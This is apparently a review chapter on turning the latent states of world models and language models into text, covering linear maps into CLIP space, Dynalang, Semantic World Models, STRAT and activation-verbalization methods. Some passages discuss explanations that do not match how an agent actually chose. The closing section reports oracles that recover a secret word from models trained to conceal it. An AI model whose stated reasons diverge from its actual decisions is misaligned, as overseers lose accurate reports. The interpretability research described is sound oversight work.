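*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to explain the decisions of image classifiers. For each image, a language model and a VLM propose a new list of descriptions that are likely to be relevant to the image and the predicted class. This makes the list less likely to lack the right phrase, but every phrase on it is already plausible before the latent is used, so a reader can't judge the translation by whether it fits the scene.

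### Two founding results

The first influential result used a linear map into a language model's input space rather than a text–image embedding space. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained a single linear layer, LiMBeR, to turn an image encoder's output into input vectors for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They trained only this layer, on captioned images, and kept both models frozen. FOREWARN later used this kind of layer but also tuned the language model.

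They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP was trained on images with full captions, NF-ResNet on images with category labels, and BEiT on images alone. The table shows how often the captions named the right animal in photographs of 50 species, along with results from two broader tests. CIDEr-D measures how many informative words a caption shares with human captions, and the last column gives accuracy in answering questions about images after four worked examples.

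| Image encoder | Right animal | CIDEr-D | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 43.9 | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | 43% | 28.5 | 39.2% |
| BEiT | 13% | 18.9 | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 0.4% | 5.0 | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

When BEiT's captions named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one as in CLIP's errors. BEiT's vectors clustered by features such as living in water or having flippers, rather than by species. Extra training on category labels raised BEiT's CIDEr-D score from 18.9 to 45.3, so the labels seem to matter more than the architecture.

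Like BEiT, world models such as LeWorldModel learn without words, so a linear translator may identify the general kind of object but produce the wrong noun. BEiT is only one such encoder, though, and it learned by filling in hidden parts of still images rather than by predicting the results of actions.

The question-answering scores are less impressive than the captions. CLIP's vectors raised GPT-J's score only about three points above its score without an image, and BEiT's lowered it. Merullo and colleagues also describe "LM runoff", in which the language model, for example, recognises a beach and then mentions someone building a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text.

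A year later, in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) mapped the outputs of ordinary image encoders into CLIP's space and compared them with phrases. They fitted the maps on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and used weight decay, which acts like the ridge penalty. Across many pairs of encoders, a linear map explained over 60% of the variance in the target encoder's vectors. With these maps, encoders trained without labels could sort photographs into 17 kinds of living thing with 85% accuracy.

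Most encoders barely beat chance at naming digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders had never learned to tell digits apart, a skill that would be of little use for ImageNet. Most encoders did better on colours than the CLIP model that supplied the words, but the test had only eleven images, each a plain patch of one colour.

Training the map directly to choose the right category name raised accuracy by about 5% on tasks resembling ImageNet but lowered it by about 11% on unrelated ones, such as textures and shapes. A map trained this way can discard any information it doesn't need to tell those names apart, so whole image embeddings are the better training target for open-ended description.

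A fixed list isn't essential. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the vectors that three classifiers use to represent ImageNet categories, then used each mapped vector to guide GPT-2, a small language model, as it completed "Image of a" with one word. People judged the word relevant in 92% to 95% of cases. A vector for a whole category is much easier to name than an agent's view of one cluttered scene.

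### What a linear map can and cannot add

Moayeri and colleagues restricted themselves to linear maps because a more flexible function might change the meaning of what it translates. The effect of the restriction shows in a phrase's score. Before division by the lengths of the vectors, the score is

$$t_k \cdot (W h) = (W^\top t_k) \cdot h$$

so every phrase amounts to a fixed weighting of the latent's numbers, as in a linear probe. Unlike a probe, it has no labelled examples of its own phrase to memorise.

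Suppose one number in the latent is 1 if the mug is red and 0 if it is blue, and another does the same for the bowl. No weighted sum of the two can give "the mug and the bowl are the same colour" a high score for both matching pairs and a low score for both mismatched ones. If the phrase gets the right scores, the latent must already encode the comparison in some form, whereas a powerful decoder could have made the comparison itself. In LiMBeR, the linear layer and GPT-J together named only 0.4% of animals from an untrained encoder's vectors, which supports the same point.

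A matrix can still add content that the latent lacks. Least squares makes $Wh$ the best linear prediction of CLIP's embedding of the true image. If every mug in the training data stood on a table, the prediction for any latent that encodes a mug will include a table. The caption "A mug on a table" then scores well for a mug in mid-air, even if the latent encodes nothing about tables.

A linear map can also correct the agent's errors, just as a decoder trained on true distances could correct the error about the shiny mug. Adding four centimetres when the latent encodes shine is a linear operation, so $W$ could learn this correction if CLIP's embedding represented distance precisely enough.

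### The gap between images and texts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes how CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate cones of the shared space. The training loss permits this because an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

A simple model of the gap treats an image embedding as $c = s + g$, where $s$ is the content and $g$ is an offset shared by all images. The score of phrase $k$ is then proportional to

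$$t_k \cdot s + t_k \cdot g$$

The second term doesn't depend on the scene. If it is larger for "a robot arm" than for "a mug", the translator will favour "a robot arm" whatever the agent's latent encodes. One remedy is to compare each phrase's score with that phrase's own average over many scenes. Moayeri and colleagues did something similar when searching for images, counting a concept as present if its similarity was, for example, at least three standard deviations above its mean.

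The gap can do more damage when a network takes embeddings as input. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) connects a text–video space to a Dreamer-type world model, mainly to turn text into latents rather than latents into text. When a user types "spider running fast", a network called the connector turns the prompt's embedding into a sequence of latents that a running four-legged robot might produce. The agent then trains on trajectories simulated by the world model until its latents resemble that sequence.

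No captions existed for the robot's videos, so the connector learned from video embeddings alone. When the connector received text embeddings, the agents scored only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. Mazzaglia and colleagues then trained a second network, the aligner, to recover a video embedding from noisy copies. The aligner moves a text embedding towards nearby video embeddings, and adding it raised the score to 0.76.

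Mazzaglia and colleagues also built a version that maps from the world model's latent to the video embedding, the direction a translator needs. It predicts the embedding with a four-layer network rather than a matrix, and the agent earns reward when the predicted embedding has a high cosine similarity with the prompt's embedding. This version scored 0.70 in the main test, against 0.80 for GenRL. The aligner hardly affected its performance (0.67 without, 0.68 with).

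When an agent follows instructions, cosine similarity is used to compare states with the prompt held fixed, so the gap term $t_k \cdot g$ is the same for every state and largely drops out. A translator compares phrases for a fixed state, so the term varies and can determine which phrase scores highest. An agent that follows instructions well is therefore only indirect evidence that the same space would describe its latents well.

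Mazzaglia and colleagues found that the embedding models were biased towards human actions, and worded their prompts to suit. To make a simulated robot sit on its knees, for example, they used the prompt "praying". A translator with that phrase on its list might well mistakenly describe a kneeling robot as praying.

### Predicting inside a language-aligned space

In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict in the internal visual space of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a frozen model that finds videos matching a text. This design avoids fitting a map from the world model to the text space, and the world model's training used videos and actions but no text. For each candidate plan, the world model receives the current image and drawings of the robot's planned positions, and predicts 1,620 vectors that represent the upcoming clip. The frozen final part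 of the embedding model, the readout, condenses these into a single vector. The planner picks the plan whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the instruction's vector.

In simulation, the robot had to choose among twelve known motions to follow new instructions about cubes and printed pictures. It completed 87% of 288 tasks, while ten vision-language-action models tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. To test the space separately from the predictions, Li and colleagues gave the planner embeddings of the true futures:

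| Embedding model | Tasks completed with true futures |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% |
| Perception Encoder (CLIP-style) | 0% |

All four models relate text to images or video, but their usefulness for ranking a robot's movements ranges from excellent to none. The Perception Encoder's result is below the 8% that Li and colleagues give for picking one of the twelve candidates at random, so the model may have systematically favoured wrong motions. A translator built on its embedding space might produce fluent but badly chosen phrases, even with a perfect $W$.

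The better spaces lose the protection of a linear map because the readout is part of a model with eight billion parameters, which can do a good deal of interpretation on its own. On a real robot arm, the system followed instructions such as "pick up the object that can eat", meaning a tomato. The link between tomatoes and eating came from the embedding model, and the robot's own training did not require it. This helps with following instructions, but if the robot's state were described as "reaching for food", much of that description would come from the readout.

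The planner ranks the plans by the score, so the score at least affects the decision. "This plan's predicted outcome matched the instruction best" is therefore an accurate account of how the robot chose, whatever other information the predicted vectors contain.

### Relations, contact and motion

$W$ can only express what the target embedding holds, so a coarse target gives a coarse description. *ALPS* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how coarse these targets are by testing fifteen public encoders and its own, also called ALPS, which learned from still images and text. In simulated robot tasks, a small network used each encoder's output to estimate where the objects were, or would be up to three seconds later. The errors below are relative to those of an earlier stage of ALPS. The last column shows how often each encoder matched a photograph with one of that photograph's captions on the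 first attempt.

| Encoder | Position error | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.19 | 81.9% |
| SigLIP 2, a later model of the same type | 1.16 | 91.7% |
| DINOv3, images only | 0.87 | no text encoder |
| V-JEPA 2, video only, larger | 0.83 | no text encoder |
| ALPS | 0.83 | 93.2% |

The two image–text models in the table match captions well but locate objects poorly. If an agent's latent encodes a mug's position as precisely as V-JEPA 2 does, mapping it into CLIP's embedding space may lose much of that precision.

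ALPS does well on both, which might seem to solve the problem. But the test of position used the separate vectors for the patches of the image, while the comparison with text uses their average:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_{\text{img}} z_i = W_{\text{img}} \bar z$$

If the vector for a patch on the left changes by $+\delta$ and the vector for a patch on the right changes by $-\delta$, the average $\bar z$ stays the same, and so does the score of every phrase. Liu and colleagues offer this cancellation as one reason why a second training stage cut ALPS's position error by 17% while leaving its caption matching almost unchanged. The same training cut CLIP's position error by a quarter but lowered its caption matching by 10.9 points. If this explanation is right, much of the position information that ALPS gained stays in the patch vectors and never reaches the averaged vector that a translator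 would compare with phrases.

The text side has weaknesses too. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation and gives uneven weight to the words in a longer query. "The gripper is not touching the mug" may therefore land near "the gripper is touching the mug". They got better results by scoring "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately than by combining them in one query. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a far larger model, where splitting "pick up the cube and place it onto the picture" into two instructions raised success from 73% to 87%.

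In Li and colleagues' system, the score reliably indicated which cube an instruction meant, but was much less reliable at indicating which path would push it far enough. When they asked the system to push one of three cubes, no other cube moved in any of 300 trials, but the named cube moved the required three centimetres in only 153.

An embedding space built on single images can be nearly useless for representing motion. In GenRL's comparison, the version that predicts embeddings from latents made a two-legged robot stand perfectly with an image model (a score of 1.01) but scored 0.05 on making it run. With a video model, the running score rose to 0.70. Even the video model distinguished poorly between forward and backward flips, so Mazzaglia and colleagues counted both as correct. A translator using that space would have little basis for saying which way the robot flipped.

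### Content that no caption mentions

Many agents also compute a *value estimate*, a prediction of how much reward will follow from the present state. GenRL's agents learn one from their latents. An engineer would like to see a low estimate translated as "this grasp will probably fail", but a photograph of the grasp looks the same whatever the agent expects, and captions don't mention the agent's expectations.

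The least-squares fit handles such content in one of two ways. If the part of the latent that supports the value estimate is unrelated to anything in the image embeddings, $W$ gives it a weight near zero and the description omits it. The omission doesn't cause a low score or an odd phrase, because the visible part of the scene still matches well.

If the estimate correlates with something visible, $W$ may translate it as that visible feature instead. For example, high values in training might usually occur when the arm is holding the mug. Suppose the gripper is now empty but the agent wrongly expects to succeed. The high value pushes $Wh$ towards "a robot holding a mug", and that phrase can be the closest match even though the latent correctly encodes an empty gripper. An engineer would then look for a fault in the robot's vision rather than in its mistaken expectation of reward.

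## Training world models to predict language

A matrix, a decoder or a VLM can only translate what the agent's latent state contains, and training may have left out the information an engineer wants. Researchers can instead change the training so that the latent state has to hold enough information to support sentences about the world. Das and colleagues did this with the comparison agent that learned from their questions as well as from exploring. A world model can learn in a similar way, by predicting text alongside images and rewards.

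### A language term in the loss

The combined loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$$

The language loss is usually the cross-entropy between predicted and actual words. Without a stop-gradient, the gradient passed back to the encoder includes the term $\lambda\, \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} / \partial z$, so training changes the encoder to make the words easier to predict from its latents.

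The weight $\lambda$ on the language loss determines how much image information the latent gives up to help predict text. Suppose a latent has room for one more yes-or-no distinction. It could store whether the mug is red or blue, which are equally likely, or whether the mug casts a shadow. Storing the colour would lower the language loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and storing the shadow would lower the image loss by 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent stores the colour. With $\lambda = 0.1$, storing the colour would lower the total loss by only 0.07, so the latent stores the shadow. If the text mentioned the colour in only one scene out of ten, the latent would store the shadow even with $\lambda = 1$.

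### Dynalang

Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, extended the third version of Dreamer to text and called the result Dynalang. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, the agent receives one image $x_t$ and one token $l_t$, which is a word or part of a word. If nobody is speaking, the token is blank. A long sentence arrives over many steps while the agent keeps moving.
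2. The encoder compresses the image and the token into a latent $z_t$, using a recurrent memory $h_t$ of earlier steps.
3. A sequence model predicts the next latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ from the current latent, the memory and the action.
4. A decoder rebuilds the image, the token, the reward and a flag for whether the episode continues.
5. The policy learns from imagined rollouts. It reads $h_t$ and $z_t$, the same vectors as the decoder.

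The full loss for the world model is

$$\lVert \hat x_t - x_t \rVert^2 + \text{CE}(\hat l_t, l_t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{continue}} + 0.1 \max\!\big(1, D_{KL}[z_t \,\|\, \text{sg}(\hat z_t)]\big) + 0.5 \max\!\big(1, D_{KL}[\text{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat z_t]\big)$$

The language term, the cross-entropy CE, has a weight of 1. By itself, it only teaches the model to store the token it has just received. The last term trains the sequence model to predict the next latent, which encodes the next token, and the term before it makes the latents easier to predict. To predict text, Dynalang runs the sequence model forward and decodes a token from the predicted latent.

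Lin and colleagues show this in HomeGrid, a simulated house in which the agent finds and tidies objects. In one example, the agent saw plates on the kitchen counter at step 30. When it later received the words "the plates are in the", the model predicted "kitchen" as the most likely next token. The agent had learned the plates' location from an image, so the latent state connected what it had seen with a word.

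The model is trained to predict what the speaker in the environment will say. In HomeGrid, the speaker is a script that gives helpful hints, so the predicted words also describe the house fairly accurately. If people in a home kept saying that the plates were in the cupboard when they were on the counter, the same loss would train the model to predict "cupboard", even if its latent state correctly represented the plates as being on the counter.

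In LangRoom, another environment from Lin and colleagues, Dynalang answers questions. The room holds objects in fixed places with random colours, and the agent can output one token per step as well as move. Asked for the colour of the ball, it walks to the ball's corner and outputs "it is blue". It gets a reward for the right colour, so the answer is an action chosen by the policy. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the agent didn't learn to answer from reward alone, but it did once the researchers added a penalty that kept the policy's choice of token close to the world model's prediction of the next one.

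Text also helped the agent act. In HomeGrid, hints about where objects are or how a bin opens raised Dynalang's score, while the score of R2D2, which has no world model, fell as the hints became more varied. However, the two agents are very different, and each result comes from only two training runs. A closer comparison used a version of Dynalang that kept the world model but gave the text only to the policy. This version did clearly worse than the original on the first stage of a game with a written manual, so modelling text and images together seems to matter.

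Among later papers, *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) trains on text about how an environment works, and criticizes an earlier world model because its language mostly described observations. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) connects instructions directly to the world model's latent space. Its success rate in one environment was 44 percentage points higher than that of a separate vision-language model tuned on the same environment, but in a second environment the gap was under 7 points. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists three recent methods that train the policy's own parameters to predict the results of its actions. Much of this newer work concerns language agents, whose observations and actions are already text, as described in *Policy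 and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026).

In *SG-WAM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use features instead of words as the training target. Their planner, a vision-language model, learns to predict how a language-aligned image encoder would represent future frames. They argue that text is too coarse to specify where and when a robot should make contact.

### Explanations that decide what an agent learns

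A language loss can also change what the agent does. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for choosing the odd one out among four objects, which was unique in a single respect, such as colour or texture. The agents received images but no words as input. During training, a program wrote explanations, and a small network attached to the agents' memory had to predict them. The prediction errors were used to update the memory as well as the small network.

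Some explanations described the object in front of the agent, and others named the feature that made a choice right or wrong. Agents that learned to predict both kinds solved the task over 90% of the time. Agents without explanations stayed near chance in a 3D room but learned part of the task in a simpler 2D version, mostly the episodes in which position or colour mattered.

Giving the explanations to the agent as input didn't help, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a training target. Predicting explanations drawn at random from other rooms didn't help either, so the benefit didn't come from predicting just any text. An image supplies much more information than a sentence, but agents that only reconstructed images learned less than agents that predicted explanations.

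One experiment tested which feature the agents relied on. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three and earn the same reward. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth no unique feature. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

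The reward was the same in every group, so the explanations must have caused the difference. The results for shape and texture are the strongest evidence of this, since agents preferred colour anyway. Lampinen and colleagues used only three training runs per group, but the effect is large. A language loss can therefore change which content an agent relies on, as well as which content a decoder can read.

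In a harder task, agents trained on explanations learned to experiment, while agents trained on reward alone did not. Each episode had four trials, and the agent had to discover which one feature determined the reward. In the first three trials, it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and then find out whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. The fourth trial was worth ten times as much and tested whether the agent had identified the feature.

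### Predicting answers instead of frames

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, let language replace the prediction of images altogether. Their model, SWM, receives the current image $S$, a planned sequence of actions $a$ and a question $Q$ about the situation afterwards, such as "Is the red moon touching the blue cube?" It learns to give the true answer $A$ a high probability, with the loss

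$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A \mid S, a, Q)$$

Berg and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and added a matrix that converts each action into a vector the same size as the model's word vectors. They generated the questions and answers from the simulator's records. Most blocks start apart, so the answer to whether two blocks were touching would usually be "no", and they balanced the answers in training to correct for this.

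To plan, one writes down questions $Q_i$ with the desired answers $A_i^*$ and weights $W_i$, and looks for the actions with the highest value

$$V(S, a) = \sum_i W_i \, p(A_i^* \mid S, a, Q_i)$$

For easy tasks, Berg and colleagues sampled many action sequences and shifted the plan towards the best. For harder tasks, they started with a sequence proposed by a policy trained on demonstrations and adjusted its actions step by step along the gradient of $V$. This raised the average success rate from 14% to 82% in LangTable, where a robot pushes blocks around a table, and from 45% to 76% in OGBench, where a robot reaches for and stacks cubes.

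SWM answered 93% of the questions correctly in LangTable and 97% in OGBench. It scored about 88% in both environments when the scenes had new block colours or backgrounds. The table compares SWM with a model that generates video of the future and then answers questions about the frames, as in the image route to captions.

| Task | Policy alone | Video, then questions | SWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pushes in a row (average of four tasks) | 4% | 4% | 56% |
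| Push the blue star to the red cube, new blocks | 54% | 66% | 86% |
| Push the yellow moon to the purple cube, new blocks | 54% | 56% | 78% |
| Stack red on green, new background | 62% | 28% | 72% |
| Stack blue on yellow, new background | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The comparison shows that a robot can plan using predicted answers without predicting any frames. It doesn't isolate the effect of language, because SWM refined its plans with gradients while the video model used sampling.

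The answers also affect behaviour, since the planner ranks actions by the answers' probabilities. But the question is part of the input, so the model computes each answer separately, and the answers can contradict each other. For example, it could predict that the gripper has grasped the block and also that the gripper isn't touching it. The planner also considers only the questions on its list. If the list doesn't include whether a cup will fall over, the planner won't penalise a plan for knocking it over.

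*MobileWorldBench* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2025) applies the same idea to phones. When an agent scrolls through a news app, predicting the new screen pixel by pixel would require guessing the exact headlines. A sentence such as "more articles will appear" is easier to get right and usually enough to choose an action. In the benchmark, a model receives a screenshot and an action, then either describes the next screen in writing or answers yes-or-no questions about it. The benchmark has 250 description cases and 1,787 questions. GPT-4o grades the descriptions from 0 to 15 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, using the real next screenshot as a reference.

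| Who predicts | Questions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.1% | 11.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 12.08 |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 12.00 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 65.1% | 12.16 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 67.3% | 11.84 |
| The same 8-billion model, tuned | 71.4% | 12.39 |

Newer models may well score higher. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering the questions but one of the weaker ones at writing descriptions. Li and colleagues found that its descriptions were long and detailed but contained invented content. They were therefore a poor guide to how well the model could predict the next screen.

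Predicting screens in words also helped a phone agent choose actions. The agent proposed several actions, the tuned model described the predicted result of each, and another model scored the descriptions against the goal. This raised the success rate on a set of Android tasks from 46.9% to 54.3%. Scoring the actions without predicting their results gave 49.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from the predictions.

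SWM and the phone models are not agents without language, because both start from models that learned from enormous amounts of text. Their internal vectors were linguistic before the models were trained on any actions, so interpreting them raises the problems that researchers already face with language models. Dynalang learns from scratch but takes text as input. Of the agents in this section so far, only those of Lampinen and colleagues perceive and act without words, and language affects their training only through the loss.

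### Are describable latents more transparent?

Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, claim that a text head can make such an agent transparent. Their method, STRAT, trains an agent in a small grid world to predict five lines of text at every step, giving its position, goal, subgoal, progress and inventory. The policy never receives the text. On most of the 60 tasks, the agent learned better than one trained without the text loss, though both failed on the hardest. Nasir and colleagues say the predicted lines also provide "a readable account of agent beliefs" with no extra overhead.

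The text head and the policy read the same vector, but they can read different parts of it. In the odd-one-out training where the correct object was unique in both shape and colour, for example, one number in the agent's memory might mark the object with the unique shape and another the object with the unique colour. If the text head reads the first number and the policy reads the second, both are always right. The combined loss is then as low as it can get, so training does not push them to read the same number. The text would explain every choice by shape even though the agent chose by colour.

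But sharing a representation should make this separation unlikely. In *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025) trained robots in simulated homes to describe their movements while searching for an object or a sound. The description and the policy share most of their weights, and Kondoh and Kanezaki expect this to make the descriptions more faithful. The results of Lampinen and colleagues support this expectation, since agents that explained by shape usually chose by shape. These agents learned to predict explanations much faster than they learned the task, so the explained feature was already in memory and easy to use by the time the policy improved. This may be why their choices usually matched their explanations.

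But a text head that has only ever produced explanations about shape will mention shape on every trial, including the fewer than 15% in which the agent chose by something else. A reader would not be able to identify those trials from the wording of the explanations.

Kondoh and Kanezaki also mention that descriptions of future actions can help check whether an agent knows what to do but fails to connect this to its movements. This use assumes that an agent's description can differ from its actions. Their labels make such a difference likely, because a captioning model writes the labels for future actions by describing the shortest path to the goal. A robot that is about to take a wrong turn therefore still learns to describe the right one.

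STRAT's labels have a similar problem. Most come from the simulator, including those for the L-shaped room, so they needn't match the agent's beliefs. The tasks also have separate learning curves, which suggests that each agent trained on one task with one goal. If so, the goal line would be the same in every episode, and the text head could memorize it without using the latent. When Nasir and colleagues trained agents to predict only the goal and subgoal, performance improved little or not at all on the tasks examined.

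The progress line, by contrast, takes its label from the agent's own value estimate. It states whether the last action brought the agent "closer" or "farther", and the correct label is "closer" if the estimate rose and "farther" if it fell. If the agent wrongly expects to succeed, the correct label is still "closer". A map into CLIP's space would leave out or mistranslate such content. An agent's other internal quantities could supply labels in the same way if the designer knows where to find them and what to call them.

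Every other approach needs a person or a machine to write the text. STRAT's five lines and SWM's questions come from simulators, which keep a record of what happens that a real kitchen lacks. Berg and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could answer the questions from images instead, and the models were right 87% to 92% of the time. Li and colleagues used such models to label about 1.5 million examples. Human checks of a sample found errors in 13.8% of the labels before automatic filtering and 4.7% afterwards, which would leave roughly 70,000 wrong labels in the full set. Training on a wrong label pushes the agent's latent state towards one that predicts the mistake.

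Even perfect labels would not remove information from the latent that the text doesn't mention. The language loss trains the latent to encode what the text mentions, but no term removes the rest, and the image loss preserves it. The policy can use any of this information. Preventing that would require making the agent act only on the text. Lampinen and colleagues point to earlier work on image classification in which forcing information through language performed worse than using language only to shape the latent.

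## Does the description come from the latent or from the translator?

Training an agent to predict text can put describable content into its latent state, but a translator may still not use that content. Suppose mugs stand upright in 95% of the scenes where a robot arm works. A translator that ignores the arm's latent and always writes "the mug is upright" will be right 95% of the time. So even if a translator's descriptions usually match the scene, that doesn't establish that they are faithful to the latent.

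It is hard to tell when a robot's translator is adding information of its own, because nobody has an independent record of what the latent encodes. Experimenters have more control with language models, because they can train a model on invented facts that its translator has never been trained on, then check which facts appear in the translation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* on two methods for describing the internal vectors (activations) of language models.

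### Two ways to put activations into words

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a method that needs no training if the translator is a copy of the *target*, the model under study:

1. Run the target on a text and copy its activation for one word.
2. Run the translator on a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the translator's own vector for X with the copied activation, and let the translator finish the sentence.

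If the activation was copied from the word "France" and the translator writes "Paris", the activation may have encoded the capital, or it may have encoded only the country and the translator's remaining layers supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later computation can add information, so the activation may not have stored everything the translator writes. They also propose using a more capable model to describe a weaker one. This can make the descriptions richer, but it also gives the translator more knowledge of its own to add.

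*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces the second method, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes the translator on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, if the target is instructed to talk like a pirate, the translator learns to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from the target's activations. The training works the same way as for the questions about the L-shaped room, but the decoder is far larger. LIT also gives the translator the activations for every word of the text, while Patchscopes copies only one activation.

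### The same answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested whether translations contain *privileged information*, which is available by inspecting the target's internal states but not by prompting it. They used six tasks from earlier evaluations of translators, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in a text, or the company that developed a product. The translators received the target's activations for the text. For comparison, a model of the same type that had not been trained as a translator received the text itself. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

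| What the answering model receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Activations for the whole text (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT and the text-only model had equal averages for Llama 3, but LIT did significantly better at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and significantly worse at naming the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). The LIT translator still needed the activations, since it had no other way to learn which country or athlete the text mentioned. But a translator can get a high score on these tasks by extracting just the name from the activations and supplying the rest from its own knowledge.

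Li and colleagues then checked how much of the text the activations hold. They trained an *inverter* on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations that the text had produced. The reconstructions were almost perfect when the inverter had the activations for every word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, but the best inverter scored 13 when it had a single activation. It tended to keep a sentence's structure but get the details wrong. For example, it changed a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to one moving to the Emirates Stadium.

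An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the full reconstructions and again averaged about 0.64 accuracy. A LIT translator could therefore work by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't prove that it works this way, but the scores would be much the same if it did.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In one case the text was about a New Zealand coin, but the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel. The LIT translator answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When a milder version of the question suggested the forint, the translator rejected that and answered with the New Zealand dollar.

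### Facts that only one of the models had learned

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food. They wrote three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, so Aziz might be a skier from France. The third uses fantasy names and attributes. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

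For each version, they fine-tuned a target on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a name, and used a translator that wasn't trained on the biographies to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". The table shows LIT's results with Llama 3 for four of the six attributes.

| What the target had learned | Answers counted as correct | Country | Food | Music | Board game |
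|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible facts | plausible | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled facts | shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled facts | plausible | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Fantasy facts | fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row shows that the countries probably came from the translator, although the first row could pass for a success. The target had learned that these people came from other places, but the translator still gave the country that fits the name in 94% of cases. It seems to have read the name from the activations and guessed the country, much as a translator that reads "mug" might add "ceramic".

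The zeros for the fantasy facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned those facts, since it scored 0.86 when it completed sentences about the people's countries itself. But a fact that a model can state when prompted might not be present in its activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna". Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Activation Oracles*, after repeating the test on their own version of the data. Their targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on the same facts in yes-or-no form, so the knowledge was brittle. The translator may also have failed because the task was too different from its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation among LIT's technical challenges.

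Under either explanation, it would be acceptable for the translator to leave the country unspecified, but not to name Pakistan when the target had learned something else. A reader with only the translation would have no reason to doubt it.

Li and colleagues also reversed the roles. They trained the translator on fantasy facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. A faithful translator should have got nothing right, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. That makes little difference here, because a guess also comes from the translator. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, but its scoring is lenient because the experimenters insert the activation at every layer in turn and give credit if any of the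 resulting texts contains the right answer.

### Later translators do better

Karvonen and colleagues trained translators, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples of several kinds. On shuffled facts about fictional people, training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% for open models, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They also tested the oracles on targets that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the target's internals. The word wasn't in the text, so the oracle must have obtained information from the activations that a reader of the text would lack. These success rates are still low, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

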